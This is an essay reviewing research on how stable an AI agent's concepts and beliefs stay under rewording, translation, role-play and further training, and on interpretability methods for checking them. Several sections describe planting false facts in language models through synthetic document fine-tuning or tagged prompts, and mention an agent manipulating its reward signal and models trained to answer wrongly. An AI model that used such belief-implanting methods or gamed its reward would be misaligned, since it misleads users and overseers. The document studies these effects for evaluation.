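In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) says an agent faces an "ontological crisis" when its goal no longer makes sense in its new picture of the world. Suppose an agent believes in classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not include them at all. The agent can't tell which states of the world satisfy its goal until it translates the goal into the new ontology.

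A programmer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, since these stay the same whatever the agent believes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

He instead looks for a map, φ, from the new ontology to the old one. For each new state s, φ gives a probability to each old state r. If U(r) is the value of an old state, then the value of a new state is

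U_new(s) = Σ φ(r | s) U(r), summed over all the old states r.

A computer search chooses φ and a second map in the opposite direction so that each model predicts the other's results as accurately as possible, both for what the agent's actions will do and for what the agent will see. In effect, the search finds the closest thing to an isomorphism that the two ontologies allow.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. This is the best map from ten runs of the search:

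| New cell | Matching old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about a half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The translated goal gives a value of 1 to the new right-hand end and 0 to every other cell, as most people would expect. Other goals translate less cleanly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old cell 3, the new cell 4 would have a value of 1 and the middle cell a value of about 0.5, although no cell partly satisfied the old goal.

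The corridor is an easy case because both ontologies consist of cells and the agent's actions and sensations stay the same. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes ontic shifts from larger, ontological ones. An ontic shift changes which individuals an agent believes in, as when someone learns that there is a dog called Fido. An ontological shift changes which kinds it believes in, as when someone decides that dogs don't exist, or comes to think of them as an entirely different sort of thing. The essay describes the risk that a system designed to accept correction from people might stop believing in human beings and then do something strange and possibly catastrophic. Developers might try to prevent this by locking the system's ontology, but a system that can't form new concepts may not be able to learn much.

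### Separate scores for keeping and revising

Because a learning agent has to change, durability can't mean that everything stays the same. It is the degree to which an agent's conceptual structure stays coherent, and changes only where it should, when wording, context, evidence or training changes. To measure it, a tester needs one list of commitments that should survive a particular change and another of commitments that the change should overturn. The two scores are

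retention = commitments that survive / commitments that should survive

revision = commitments that change correctly / commitments that should change.

In an invented example, an agent that has always classed whales as fish learns that they are mammals. The tester checks 20 commitments that should stand, such as "whales live in the sea", and 20 that should change, such as "whales lay eggs". The agent keeps 18 of the first 20 and revises only 8 of the second 20, so retention is 90% and revision is 40%. The table compares this agent with three others on a single stability score, which counts how many of the 40 commitments stay the same.

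| Agent | Retention | Revision | Commitments unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent in the example | 90% | 40% | 75% |
| One that revises perfectly | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| One that ignores the news | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| One that changes every answer correctly where it should, and wrongly elsewhere | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The stability score is highest for the agent that learned nothing, and it ranks the agent in the example higher than the one that revised perfectly. A change should count towards revision only if the new commitment is right. For example, an agent that stops saying whales lay eggs and starts saying they reproduce by splitting in two has changed its mind without understanding what it was told.

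With only twenty questions per list, both figures are imprecise. If the questions are independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 70% to 97% for retention and 22% to 61% for revision, so the two rates probably differ.

The tester also has to decide which commitments belong on which list. A zoology textbook can settle this for whales, but experts may disagree about a deeper shift. For example, physicists who learn that a table is mostly empty space might disagree about whether to stop calling it solid.

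An observer who can only talk to the agent, or have someone retrain it, can put its picture of whales under roughly increasing strain:

| Probe | Example | What a failure might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Ask "Do whales lay eggs?" and then "Do baby whales hatch?" | The answer depends on familiar wording |
| Translation and back | Ask the same question in German, then in English translated from the German | The knowledge is tied to one language, or the translation changed the question |
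| New context or role | Ask while the agent plays a medieval sailor | The agent has changed its belief, or is acting |
| Distant consequences | Ask what a newborn whale needs in its first hour | The agent has learned a sentence without connecting it to anything else |
| Counter-argument | Object that whales have fins, so they must be fish | The belief is shallow, or the agent gives in too easily |
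| Further training | Train the agent on text about sharks, then ask about whales again | New learning has damaged old knowledge |

Rewording, translation and role-play give the agent no new evidence about whales, so they should not change its commitments. Questions about a revision's distant consequences show how far it has spread. An argument or a new body of text may be a good reason to change, so the tester has to decide whether it is before scoring the answer.

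### The same question in other words

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) counts a language model as robust if its predictions stay the same when a rewording preserves the meaning. The test gives the model each multiple-choice question once in its original form and once as a paraphrase, and reports the difference in accuracy. This measure is looser than the definition because changes in individual answers can cancel out. If a model answers ten questions correctly only in the original wording and another ten only in the paraphrase, the difference is zero even though twenty answers have changed.

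The paraphrases also have to mean the same thing. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) requires paraphrases to have the same truth conditions as the original, add no new sub-questions, and leave the name of the key answer unchanged. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), two judges checked each paraphrase, and the researchers discarded any that either judge faulted. In these prompts, a model has to choose what to put first, as when rain starts to fall on an unframed watercolour and a spaniel in a waterproof coat. Across 262 matched prompts, none of the four models' choices shifted by a statistically reliable amount. The paper limits this conclusion to the rewrites it tested, but the result is some evidence that models don't always depend on exact wording.

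Research on how models represent truth is less reassuring. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained more than 2,000 classifiers to separate true statements from false ones in ten models. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. They then altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, negation, odd word order ("Much to learn, you still have") and translation into French and Spanish. To measure how unfamiliar the altered statements were to a model, they used perplexity. For a statement with N tokens,

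perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)).

If the perplexity is 20, the model was on average as uncertain about each token as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

For Llama 3.1 8B, internal classifiers had an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original wording, but it fell as the wording became less familiar. The AUC fell at least as steeply with a linguistic probe, in which the researchers asked the model whether each statement was true and compared the probabilities it gave to the two answers. The problem therefore isn't limited to internal classifiers. The decline was also about as steep for questions the model had answered correctly on a standard test, so good performance on the test didn't prevent it.

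Haller and colleagues conclude that the knowledge itself is brittle. That may be partly right, but a typo can also remove information. If it changes a city's name, a model with a good picture of the world may still be unable to identify the city. The translation results are harder to explain this way, because translation lowered the AUC without making the statements measurably less familiar. Errors by the translation program may have contributed to the drop. Negation did not harm the non-linear classifiers' performance, even though it reversed the truth of every statement.

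The design of such a test strongly affects what its results can show. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) examines five models that researchers had trained to give wrong answers. In all five, an "honesty" direction in the hidden states had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on 106 questions reworded in three ways. The researchers trained the classifier on one wording and tested it on others, so the models may have kept the distinction and encoded it in a different direction. Haller and colleagues trained new classifiers on each kind of altered statement, so their results are better evidence about what the models had lost.

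### The same question in another language

*Alignment from equivariance II*, an online essay, proposes using translation to separate what a language model means from how it says it. The observer asks the model a question in English of the form "Should I do X?", has the same model translate the question into German, and then asks the German version. If the answers are "yes" and "ja", the model is language-equivariant for that question. For longer answers, the model responds in both languages and then judges whether each response is a reasonable translation of the other. The hope is that a set of questions that pass this test would reveal what the model means, whichever words it uses.

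The essay reports no results. It assumes that a bilingual agent's moral beliefs survive translation, and treats this as intuitive rather than arguing for it. The beliefs may well survive, but translation can change the question used to test them. Suppose an agent speaks both English and the language in which "gar" covers dogs and wolves. "Should I let the wolf into the house?" becomes "Should I let the gar into the house?", which may be translated back as a question about a dog. A sensible agent would answer the two questions differently without having changed its mind. Ordinary languages cause milder versions of the same problem, since a Russian translator has to turn "blue" into either "goluboy" or "siniy".

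Agreement is also weak evidence unless the questions are well chosen. If a model answers yes to 90% of questions in each language regardless of content, its two answers will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Adding questions whose correct answer is no would expose this bias. Having people do the translating would prevent the model from repeating the same mistake at every step.

*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) avoids rewarding a model for being wrong in two languages by looking only at claims the model judges correctly in English:

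consistency = 1 − P(wrong in the other language | right in English).

If a model judges 80 claims correctly in English and 60 of those correctly in another language, its consistency is 75%. This measure suits a fact-checker, but it leaves out consistent errors, which are also evidence of how the model pictures the world. A model that judges "whales lay eggs" to be true in every language probably groups whales with egg-laying animals. Accuracy and agreement therefore need separate scores.

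The evidence on facts is mostly discouraging. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) tested four models, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 4 Maverick, and describes their behaviour as "systematically unstable". For each fact, the researchers drew ten answers at each of two levels of randomness, converted them all into English, and compared the spread of answers between languages. Drawing many answers was important because a model may give different answers to the same question even in the same language.

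Von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) report in *PolyFact* that language models often fail to reliably express in other languages what they learned mostly from English text. The researchers used a set of 60,000 facts in 12 languages to compare ways of fixing this. Ordinary training on correct answers gave the best accuracy on questions like those in the training set, but not the best consistency. The gains from the method that improved consistency most did not carry over to answers in the model's own words.

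Such failures needn't mean that a model has a separate picture of the world for each language. It may encode a river's location but fail to connect it to the river's name in another script. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) uses facts in 17 languages, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object that have matching versions in the other languages. Researchers can use such facts to check whether a model connects the names before testing whether it recalls the fact.

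Questions about values have produced much more agreement. Piper (2025), in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, hired translators to put 15 questions into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. She asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model each question three times per language. Most of the answers were very similar, but DeepSeek tried to talk people out of attending a protest when they asked in Chinese. ChatGPT also put good manners first among the qualities a child should learn when asked in Chinese, and tolerance when asked in English. DeepSeek chose tolerance in Chinese, which makes Chinese culture a less likely explanation for ChatGPT's answer, and Piper suspects that much of the variation is random.

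Fifteen questions are too few to establish a general rule. Piper also noticed that Claude wrote out its reasoning in English before answering in the other language. If the other models did the same, six matching answers may be closer to one measurement repeated six times than to six independent measurements. A single conceptual structure could produce this pattern, but so could a model translating an answer it learned to give in English. Making the model reason in the language of the question would help separate these explanations.

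### Playing a part

A conversation can change a model's answers without giving it any evidence. Lampinen, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to separate factual from non-factual answers in the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B (*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, 2026). A prompt declaring it "opposite day" reversed the classifier's labels. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the classifier would track the facts instead of the answer that fit the prompt.

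They then replayed a conversation in which an AI model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Gemma hadn't written any of it, but its accuracy changed as follows:

| Questions | No conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% |
| The model's own identity | 90% | 63% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

The improved classifier also reversed its verdicts on the chakra questions, but not on the general ones. A tester who asked only about general facts would conclude that retention was excellent, so some questions have to be about the subject of the conversation.

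Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role and had not changed its beliefs. They also gave Gemma a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the hidden states swung back and forth with each speaker. Science fiction stories about similar subjects had much less effect, presumably because nothing suggested the model should speak as one of the characters. The study covered only a few conversations. Smaller Gemma models changed less than the 27-billion-parameter one, so the effect may not disappear as models improve.

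An observer can partly distinguish acting from a change of mind by asking an agent the same questions before it takes on a role, during the role and after the role has clearly ended. If the agent returns to its original answers, it was probably acting. If it keeps answering in the role, it may have changed its mind or failed to notice that the role was over.

### Following a belief to its consequences

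Someone who has memorised "whales are mammals" can repeat it in any wording and still not know that whales produce milk. Questions about what a claim implies are harder to answer by repetition because they take an agent beyond the sentences it has practised, much as forced detours took the Manhattan networks off their usual routes.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in models and examined how deeply the models believed them. Because they chose the facts, they knew what should change. They planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They tried a persuasive prompt, direct edits to the network's weights, and synthetic document fine-tuning, in which another model writes many articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the false fact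 for granted, and the target model trains on them. Llama trained on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on oven temperature because heat affects how quickly ovens wear out. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses. The prompted models and those trained on documents generally applied the false fact in these tasks. The models with edited weights often adopted one aspect of it but did not form a coherent picture.

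The researchers also changed how varied the documents were while keeping their number fixed. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on questions about consequences. A tester who asked only direct questions would have missed most of the difference.

### Arguing back

Slocum and colleagues next challenged the planted beliefs. They told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue with it for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the false fact, even though they had applied it readily in the earlier tasks. The models trained on documents mostly defended it, except when it contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained to accept an inverse cube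 law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so either task alone would have given a misleading picture of what the model believed.

The models seldom abandoned a planted belief while reasoning. When Qwen3-32B reasoned at greater length about six of the false facts, it changed its position partway through no more than about 10% of the time.

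These experiments were designed to measure whether a planted belief is as firm as ordinary knowledge, which is different from durability as defined above. The planted facts are false and the second model's objections are often sound, so an agent that revises its beliefs appropriately should give way. A test of durability would use both good and bad arguments, and would reward yielding to the good ones and resisting the bad ones.

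Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model, Qwen3-8B, to accept any fact that appears in a special tag in its prompt. The training documents covered thousands of false facts, each preceded by its own tag, and the tests used facts that the model hadn't seen. A response counted as belief only if it relied on the fact and never mentioned the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, 9% of the original model's responses met this standard, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, the trained model retracted the fact more often than models trained separately on each fact.

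Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that behaviour alone can't show whether the model believes the facts or has merely learned to follow them. They therefore used the Jacobian lens to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers as the models processed responses based on the planted facts. These words were much more common in the original model than in the trained one, which handled tagged falsehoods much as it handled truths. This supports the view that the trained model wasn't privately rejecting the facts. They also trained a version that was rewarded for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. It scored higher on most belief tests, but those scores were harder to trust because the training had directly targeted the measure.

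Slocum and colleagues used internal classifiers to test whether models believed the claims planted in them, and the results were mixed. Ordinary truth classifiers labeled most of the planted claims as true. The researchers then trained stricter classifiers, on a smaller Llama model, to tell planted falsehoods from truths across 59 subjects, and tested them on a sixtieth. These identified most of the falsehoods, though not the most plausible ones. That doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved them, because the made-up documents contained unusually many words for surprise, and the classifiers may have picked up traces of that style.

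### What further training disturbs

Planting a belief is a form of further training, so it can also show what happens to the model's other knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, were real. They subtracted the average probability of "real" for the fictional things from the average for the real things, so a score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. The models that had each learned a single false fact from documents lost much of this separation, while the model trained on thousands of tagged facts kept most of it. Three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning did not detect this loss, since all the models did about as well on them as the original.

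A planted belief can also appear where it isn't relevant. In Slocum and colleagues' study, one false fact was that a government committee had unanimously supported a drug for a neurological disease. A model trained on it sometimes mentioned the drug when asked for general advice about a career in health policy. The researchers reduced this by mixing in ordinary web pages and starting every planted document with a marker that the model didn't learn to produce. A list of commitments that should survive training therefore needs to include some about subjects far from the new fact.

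### When words and concepts change separately

The main objection to all these probes is that words and concepts can change independently. An agent that has abandoned atoms for quantum physics may still say "keep the room at 20 degrees" in exactly the same circumstances, although it now understands temperature differently. A score based on wording would miss this change. It would also falsely indicate a change if an agent playing a sailor called a whale a fish while its concept of a whale stayed the same.

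A good probe scores the conclusions an agent draws and the choices it makes, and treats its vocabulary as secondary. Suppose an agent that says "gar" for both dogs and wolves starts to call wolves "lobos". If it expects lobos to live in the forest, keeps them out of the house and won't leave them alone with the sheep, as it did with forest gars, then the concept has probably survived the change of name. If it keeps the word "gar" but begins to let forest gars sleep by the fire, something in its picture of them has changed. The probe tests for second-order isomorphism between the agent's world pictures at two times.

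This reply is convincing for any change that affects what the agent infers or does, including the changes that matter most for its goals. But it depends on the observer asking about the right consequences. Otherwise, the observer could miss a hidden distinction, like those of the light-switch machine that counts flips modulo four, or mistake a human simulator for a direct translator.

Looking inside the agent is of limited help, because the outputs of the classifier that Lampinen and colleagues trained reversed when Gemma's answers did. To distinguish a performance from a change in belief, they relied partly on what happened when the speaker changed. An observer can test this with words alone.

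## How could an inference from words to concepts be validated?

Suppose an observer questions the agent that says "gar" for both dogs and wolves, and concludes that it has a separate concept for each. To validate this inference, the observer needs evidence about the agent's concepts that doesn't depend on the same interpretation of its words. Asking the agent whether the conclusion is right wouldn't provide that evidence, because the observer would have to interpret the reply too.

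Nobody can observe a concept directly, so researchers have to check their inferences indirectly. They can use the inferred concepts to predict behaviour they haven't seen yet, compare them with the agent's hidden states, or alter a hidden state and see whether the agent's speech changes as expected. They can also test their method on a system whose structure they already know.

### Predicting unseen behaviour

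A good account of an agent's concepts should predict answers that weren't used to produce the account. If an agent calls both dogs and wolves "gars" but distinguishes between them, an observer who has heard it talk about gars by the fire and gars in the forest should be able to predict which gars it will leave alone with the sheep.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) applied this check to beliefs. The researchers gave language models 500 cases in each of three domains, and each case involved an unknown yes-or-no fact. The models had to judge patients' risk of kidney disease, work out whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and predict which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average. The researchers asked 16 questions about each case. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as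 whether to vote a player out of the game.

Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number z, the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers. Some questions gave the model a threshold τ and told it to act only if the probability was higher. For these, they assumed that

logit Pr(the model acts) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose that α is 0, β is 4 and the threshold is one third. A model with a degree of belief of 0.5 will then act 94% of the time, and one with a degree of belief of 0.2 will act 6% of the time.

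The researchers estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions explained about 60% to 90% of the variation in the held-out answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. The researchers also expressed the same threshold in other ways. For example, a threshold of one third is equivalent to a bet at 2:1 odds, or to an instruction to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. For the best models, the formula still explained about 60% to 80% of the variation when the researchers fitted it to two of these versions and predicted answers to the third, or when they moved to a new domain.

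The formula has to be this simple for the result to mean anything, because a sufficiently flexible formula could fit any behaviour by encoding all 16 answers in the digits of a single number. Smolin and Wilder therefore required that a higher degree of belief always push a decision in the same direction. This requirement is a practical answer to Newman's objection, because it fixes the relation between belief and behaviour before anyone looks at the answers. More flexible formulas, including one with two hidden numbers instead of one, did not make detectably better predictions.

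Successful prediction rules out the possibility that each answer depends only on the wording of its question, but it can't distinguish agents that behave alike for different reasons. A human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, could also give 16 answers that fit a single number. Smolin and Wilder chose the facts in question, so their results don't show whether a model left to itself would sort patients by their risk of kidney disease.

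### Agreement with hidden states

An observer can check conclusions drawn from an agent's language against the agent's hidden states. If they match, the structure the observer describes is unlikely to exist only in the agent's answers. Schiekiera and colleagues did this by comparing models' choices among nouns with the models' internal similarity maps. Other researchers infer a distinction from speech, then train a classifier to find it in the hidden states.

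A powerful classifier might work out the distinction itself from other information in the hidden states. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) addresses this problem for classifiers that predict which answer the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 will eventually give to a multiple-choice question. The best classifier was right 88% of the time. A simpler, linear one was right only 32% of the time, and anyone who had tried only that one would have concluded that the hidden states contained little information about the answer. When the researchers trained the best classifier on random labels, its accuracy fell to 28%, no better than chance. They conclude that it reads information out of the model without doing extra computation of its own.

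The random-label control makes it less likely that the 88% came from a flaw in the test, such as one answer being much more common than the others. But it doesn't show whether the classifier works out the answers itself, because a classifier that did would also fail to learn random labels, which follow no rule. Researchers could test this by giving the classifier the hidden states of a model that can't answer the questions.

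### The same answers from different maps

A very small network can illustrate a more basic problem with similarity maps. The network takes the name of an animal and outputs two numbers. The first is 1 if the animal is large and 0 if it is small, and the second is 1 if it is wild and 0 if it is tame. The network has a hidden layer with two values and a readout that turns those values into the outputs.

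In the original network, the hidden values are the same as the outputs, so the hidden vectors are (1, 0) for a dog, (1, 1) for a wolf and (0, 1) for a fox. Suppose we multiply the first hidden value by ten and have the readout divide it by ten. The outputs don't change, but the angles between the hidden vectors do. We could do the same to the second value instead.

| Network | Dog | Wolf | Fox | Dog–wolf cosine | Wolf–fox cosine |
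|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | .71 | .71 |
| Size stretched | (10, 0) | (10, 1) | (0, 1) | .995 | .10 |
| Wildness stretched | (1, 0) | (1, 10) | (0, 10) | .10 | .995 |

A researcher who mapped the hidden states would conclude that one stretched network has almost the same concept of a wolf as of a dog, and that the other has almost the same concept of a wolf as of a fox. Representational similarity analysis would give the two stretched maps a correlation of about −0.34. But both networks answer every question in the same way, so observing their behaviour could not show which map was right.

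*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies this problem in general for two-layer linear networks. Such a network computes W₂W₁x for an input x, where W₁ turns the input into hidden values and W₂ turns the hidden values into the output. For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ without changing the output, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x. A simple choice of Q stretches one axis, but Q can also rotate or shear the hidden vectors.

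Braun and colleagues worked out every set of weights that solves a given task as well as possible. Across many of these solutions, the similarity map can be almost anything. In one example, a network learned where items belong in a hierarchy. The researchers chose weights that arranged the items' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved the task perfectly. If the weights or hidden values must also be kept small, the task and the training data completely determine the similarity map. In the hierarchy example, nearby items then have similar hidden vectors. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific and the others task-agnostic.

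They then gradually changed the networks' weights without changing their outputs on the training data. For task-agnostic networks, the correlations from similarity analysis rose and fell unpredictably. For task-specific networks, the correlations stayed constant, but two kinds of task-specific network still had different maps for the same task. Switching to linear regression didn't solve the problem, because how well one network's hidden values predicted another's depended mainly on the kinds of network and much less on whether the two computed the same thing.

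The result proves only that such networks are possible. Braun and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training will produce an elephant, and they find a good reason why it might not. If small random errors affect the weights, the part of a network's expected error that depends on its design is proportional to

(sum of squared hidden values) + (sum of squared readout weights),

provided that we scale the errors suitably. For the animal network this comes to 4 + 2 = 6. It is about 203 for either stretched version, so errors in the weights would do far more harm. The lowest possible value is about 5.5, and in the network that achieves it the wolf is again equally similar to the dog and the fox. A network that has to tolerate errors in its weights will therefore tend to have a task-specific map. Noise in the inputs doesn't have this effect, and neither does the need to perform well on new data.

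Braun and colleagues found similar freedom in a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits. They changed its weights so that its hidden values for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, yet it classified every training image as before. Language models, though much larger and more complicated, also have many sets of weights that produce the same outputs. Researchers who use a similarity map as evidence therefore need to show, or at least argue, that training has made the map task-specific.

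Braun and colleagues cite work showing other problems with similarity analysis: correlations among the test items can distort the results, different measures of similarity can lead to different conclusions, and it can be hard to match the representations of identical networks trained from different random starting points. As an example of the first problem, if every photograph of a wolf has snow in the background and every photograph of a dog has grass, a system that detects animals and a system that detects snow could have the same similarity map.

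These problems limit what a comparison such as Schiekiera and colleagues' can show. When answers and hidden states disagree, the answers may be misleading, or cosine may be the wrong measure of similarity inside the network. The animal network uses only the size and wildness of the dog and the wolf, which are the same in all three versions, and never the angle between them.

### Changing a hidden state

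Researchers can find out which internal distinctions an agent uses by altering them. If we set the hidden value for size to zero while the animal network is processing "wolf", its outputs become those for a fox. This works in all three versions, which reveals a common structure that their conflicting similarity maps obscure.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how to combine intervention with an internal classifier, using the example of whether a language model represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are", despite the singular noun just before the verb. The researchers would proceed as follows:

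1. They train a classifier to tell from the hidden states whether the subject is singular or plural, and test it on new sentences.
2. They remove this information from the hidden states and leave everything else as it was. If the model now makes mistakes with verbs, it was using the information.
3. They look at sentences where the model chose the wrong verb without any interference, and check whether the classifier also gives the wrong number for the subject.
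4. They correct the number in the hidden states. If the model then chooses the right verb, the original mistake probably came from misrepresenting the subject.

Mistakes are useful evidence because a representation, unlike a mere cause, can be wrong. If a hidden state represents wolves, it should sometimes occur when the agent mistakes a dog for a wolf, and the agent should then treat the dog as a wolf.

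The same method could test the inference about the agent that says "gar". A researcher would record its hidden states for gars by the fire and gars in the forest, find the part that differs, and replace the fire version with the forest version while the agent was talking about a gar by the fire. If the agent has a concept of a wolf, it should start to worry about the sheep and want the animal out of the house, but still expect it to have fur and four legs. If it didn't respond this way, that would be evidence against the inference.

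A successful intervention shows that the agent uses information in the hidden state, but it doesn't settle what that state represents. The researcher may have swapped the representation of danger, or of the forest itself, instead of the intended concept, and many of the same changes would follow. An intervention can also put a network into a state that never occurs naturally, and the network's behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works.

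### Testing on a known structure

Researchers can also test a method on cases where they know the right answer. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) does this with hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move among hidden states and produce a symbol at each step. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the symbols can calculate exactly how likely each hidden state is. This set of probabilities is called a belief state.

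The researchers gave language models long sequences of symbols from 40 such processes and tried to recover the correct belief states from the models' hidden states by linear regression. For each sequence, they fitted the regression to 1,000 positions and tested it on another 4,000. The regression recovered the correct belief states much better than shuffled or random ones.

A harder control tests whether the model tracks the belief state or only which symbol is likely to come next. These can be impossible to separate. Suppose a process has two hidden states, A and B, and produces "x" with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B. If the process is in state A with probability p, it produces "x" with probability 0.3 + 0.5p, so any linear method that can recover one of these probabilities can recover the other. Mess3, one of the 40 processes, has this property, and the paper acknowledges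 that no linear classifier could tell the two explanations apart. In other processes, the belief state contains extra information because two hidden states can produce the same symbols now but lead to different ones later. Across the 40 processes, belief states had a larger advantage over the controls where the theory predicted it.

This is strong evidence that the method detects what it is meant to detect, at least for simple processes. Mess3 also shows where the method must fail. But knowing how the world works doesn't tell us which concepts a network has. A network can learn Othello from championship games and still treat equivalent positions differently, so a classifier's failure to find the true board might correctly reflect the network's structure.

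Even a board game can have more than one reasonable description. Early researchers tested whether Othello-GPT represented each disc as black or white. Later work found that the network's hidden states are much easier to read if each disc is labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The early researchers knew everything about the board, yet they began with categories that the network did not use in any simple way.

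### Internal evidence needs interpretation too

The Othello example shows that a hidden state has to be interpreted, just as a word does. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for treating an internal representation as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs, the representation should usually mark true sentences as true.
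- **Coherence:** it should be logically consistent and should not change when a sentence is reworded. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it to decide what to output.

No single method of validation is enough. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers that were good at telling true sentences from false ones. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The classifiers had evidently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, rather than truth itself.

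Researchers can easily add negated sentences to a test, but other rival explanations are harder to exclude. Testing a classifier's accuracy requires settled facts, which are also easy to check online and accepted by most experts, so the classifier might be detecting either of those properties instead of truth. Testing for coherence doesn't exclude every rival explanation either, because what most Westerners believe is also fairly consistent. However, researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent model shouldn't assign a high probability to both.

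To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers can change the representation and see whether the model gets worse at its task. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, someone going out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If we make a model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it might recommend the newspaper. But we generally can't predict what a model will say from its beliefs alone, because an honest model and a deceptive one could have the same beliefs and say opposite things.

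Researchers have to assume that a model is right about most simple things before they can identify which representation contains its beliefs. Interpreters of speech have to make the same assumption about speakers, under Davidson's principle of charity, so looking inside a model doesn't remove the need for it.

Some evidence suggests that models meet the four conditions. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, report that large models clearly distinguish truth from falsehood internally, and that pushing hidden states along the directions their classifiers found reliably changes what the models do. Coherence was only moderate. They found consistent directions for different subjects when they trained the classifiers on varied data. These results make it more reasonable to talk about a model's beliefs, but a model can meet all four conditions even if its concepts are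 very different from ours. For example, a representation that marks "a gar is in the house" as true doesn't show what the agent takes a gar to be.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets the more ambitious goal of building a "thought logging" system. It would take a full description of an AI system's workings, perhaps with facts about its environment, and list all the AI's propositional attitudes over time. Propositional attitudes are states such as believing that it is raining or wanting the rain to stop. Further versions could record the AI's reasons for each attitude, or the mechanism behind it. Chalmers is open to including attitudes that differ from human ones.

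An accurate log of this kind would be an excellent check on what an agent says. But someone would have to build a system that writes the log in a language people understand. If the log recorded that the agent believes a dog is by the fire, the system's designers would already have decided that a certain hidden state means "dog". They could support that decision by showing that the state usually occurs when dogs are present, but this evidence can't easily distinguish a concept of dogs from a concept of tame animals.

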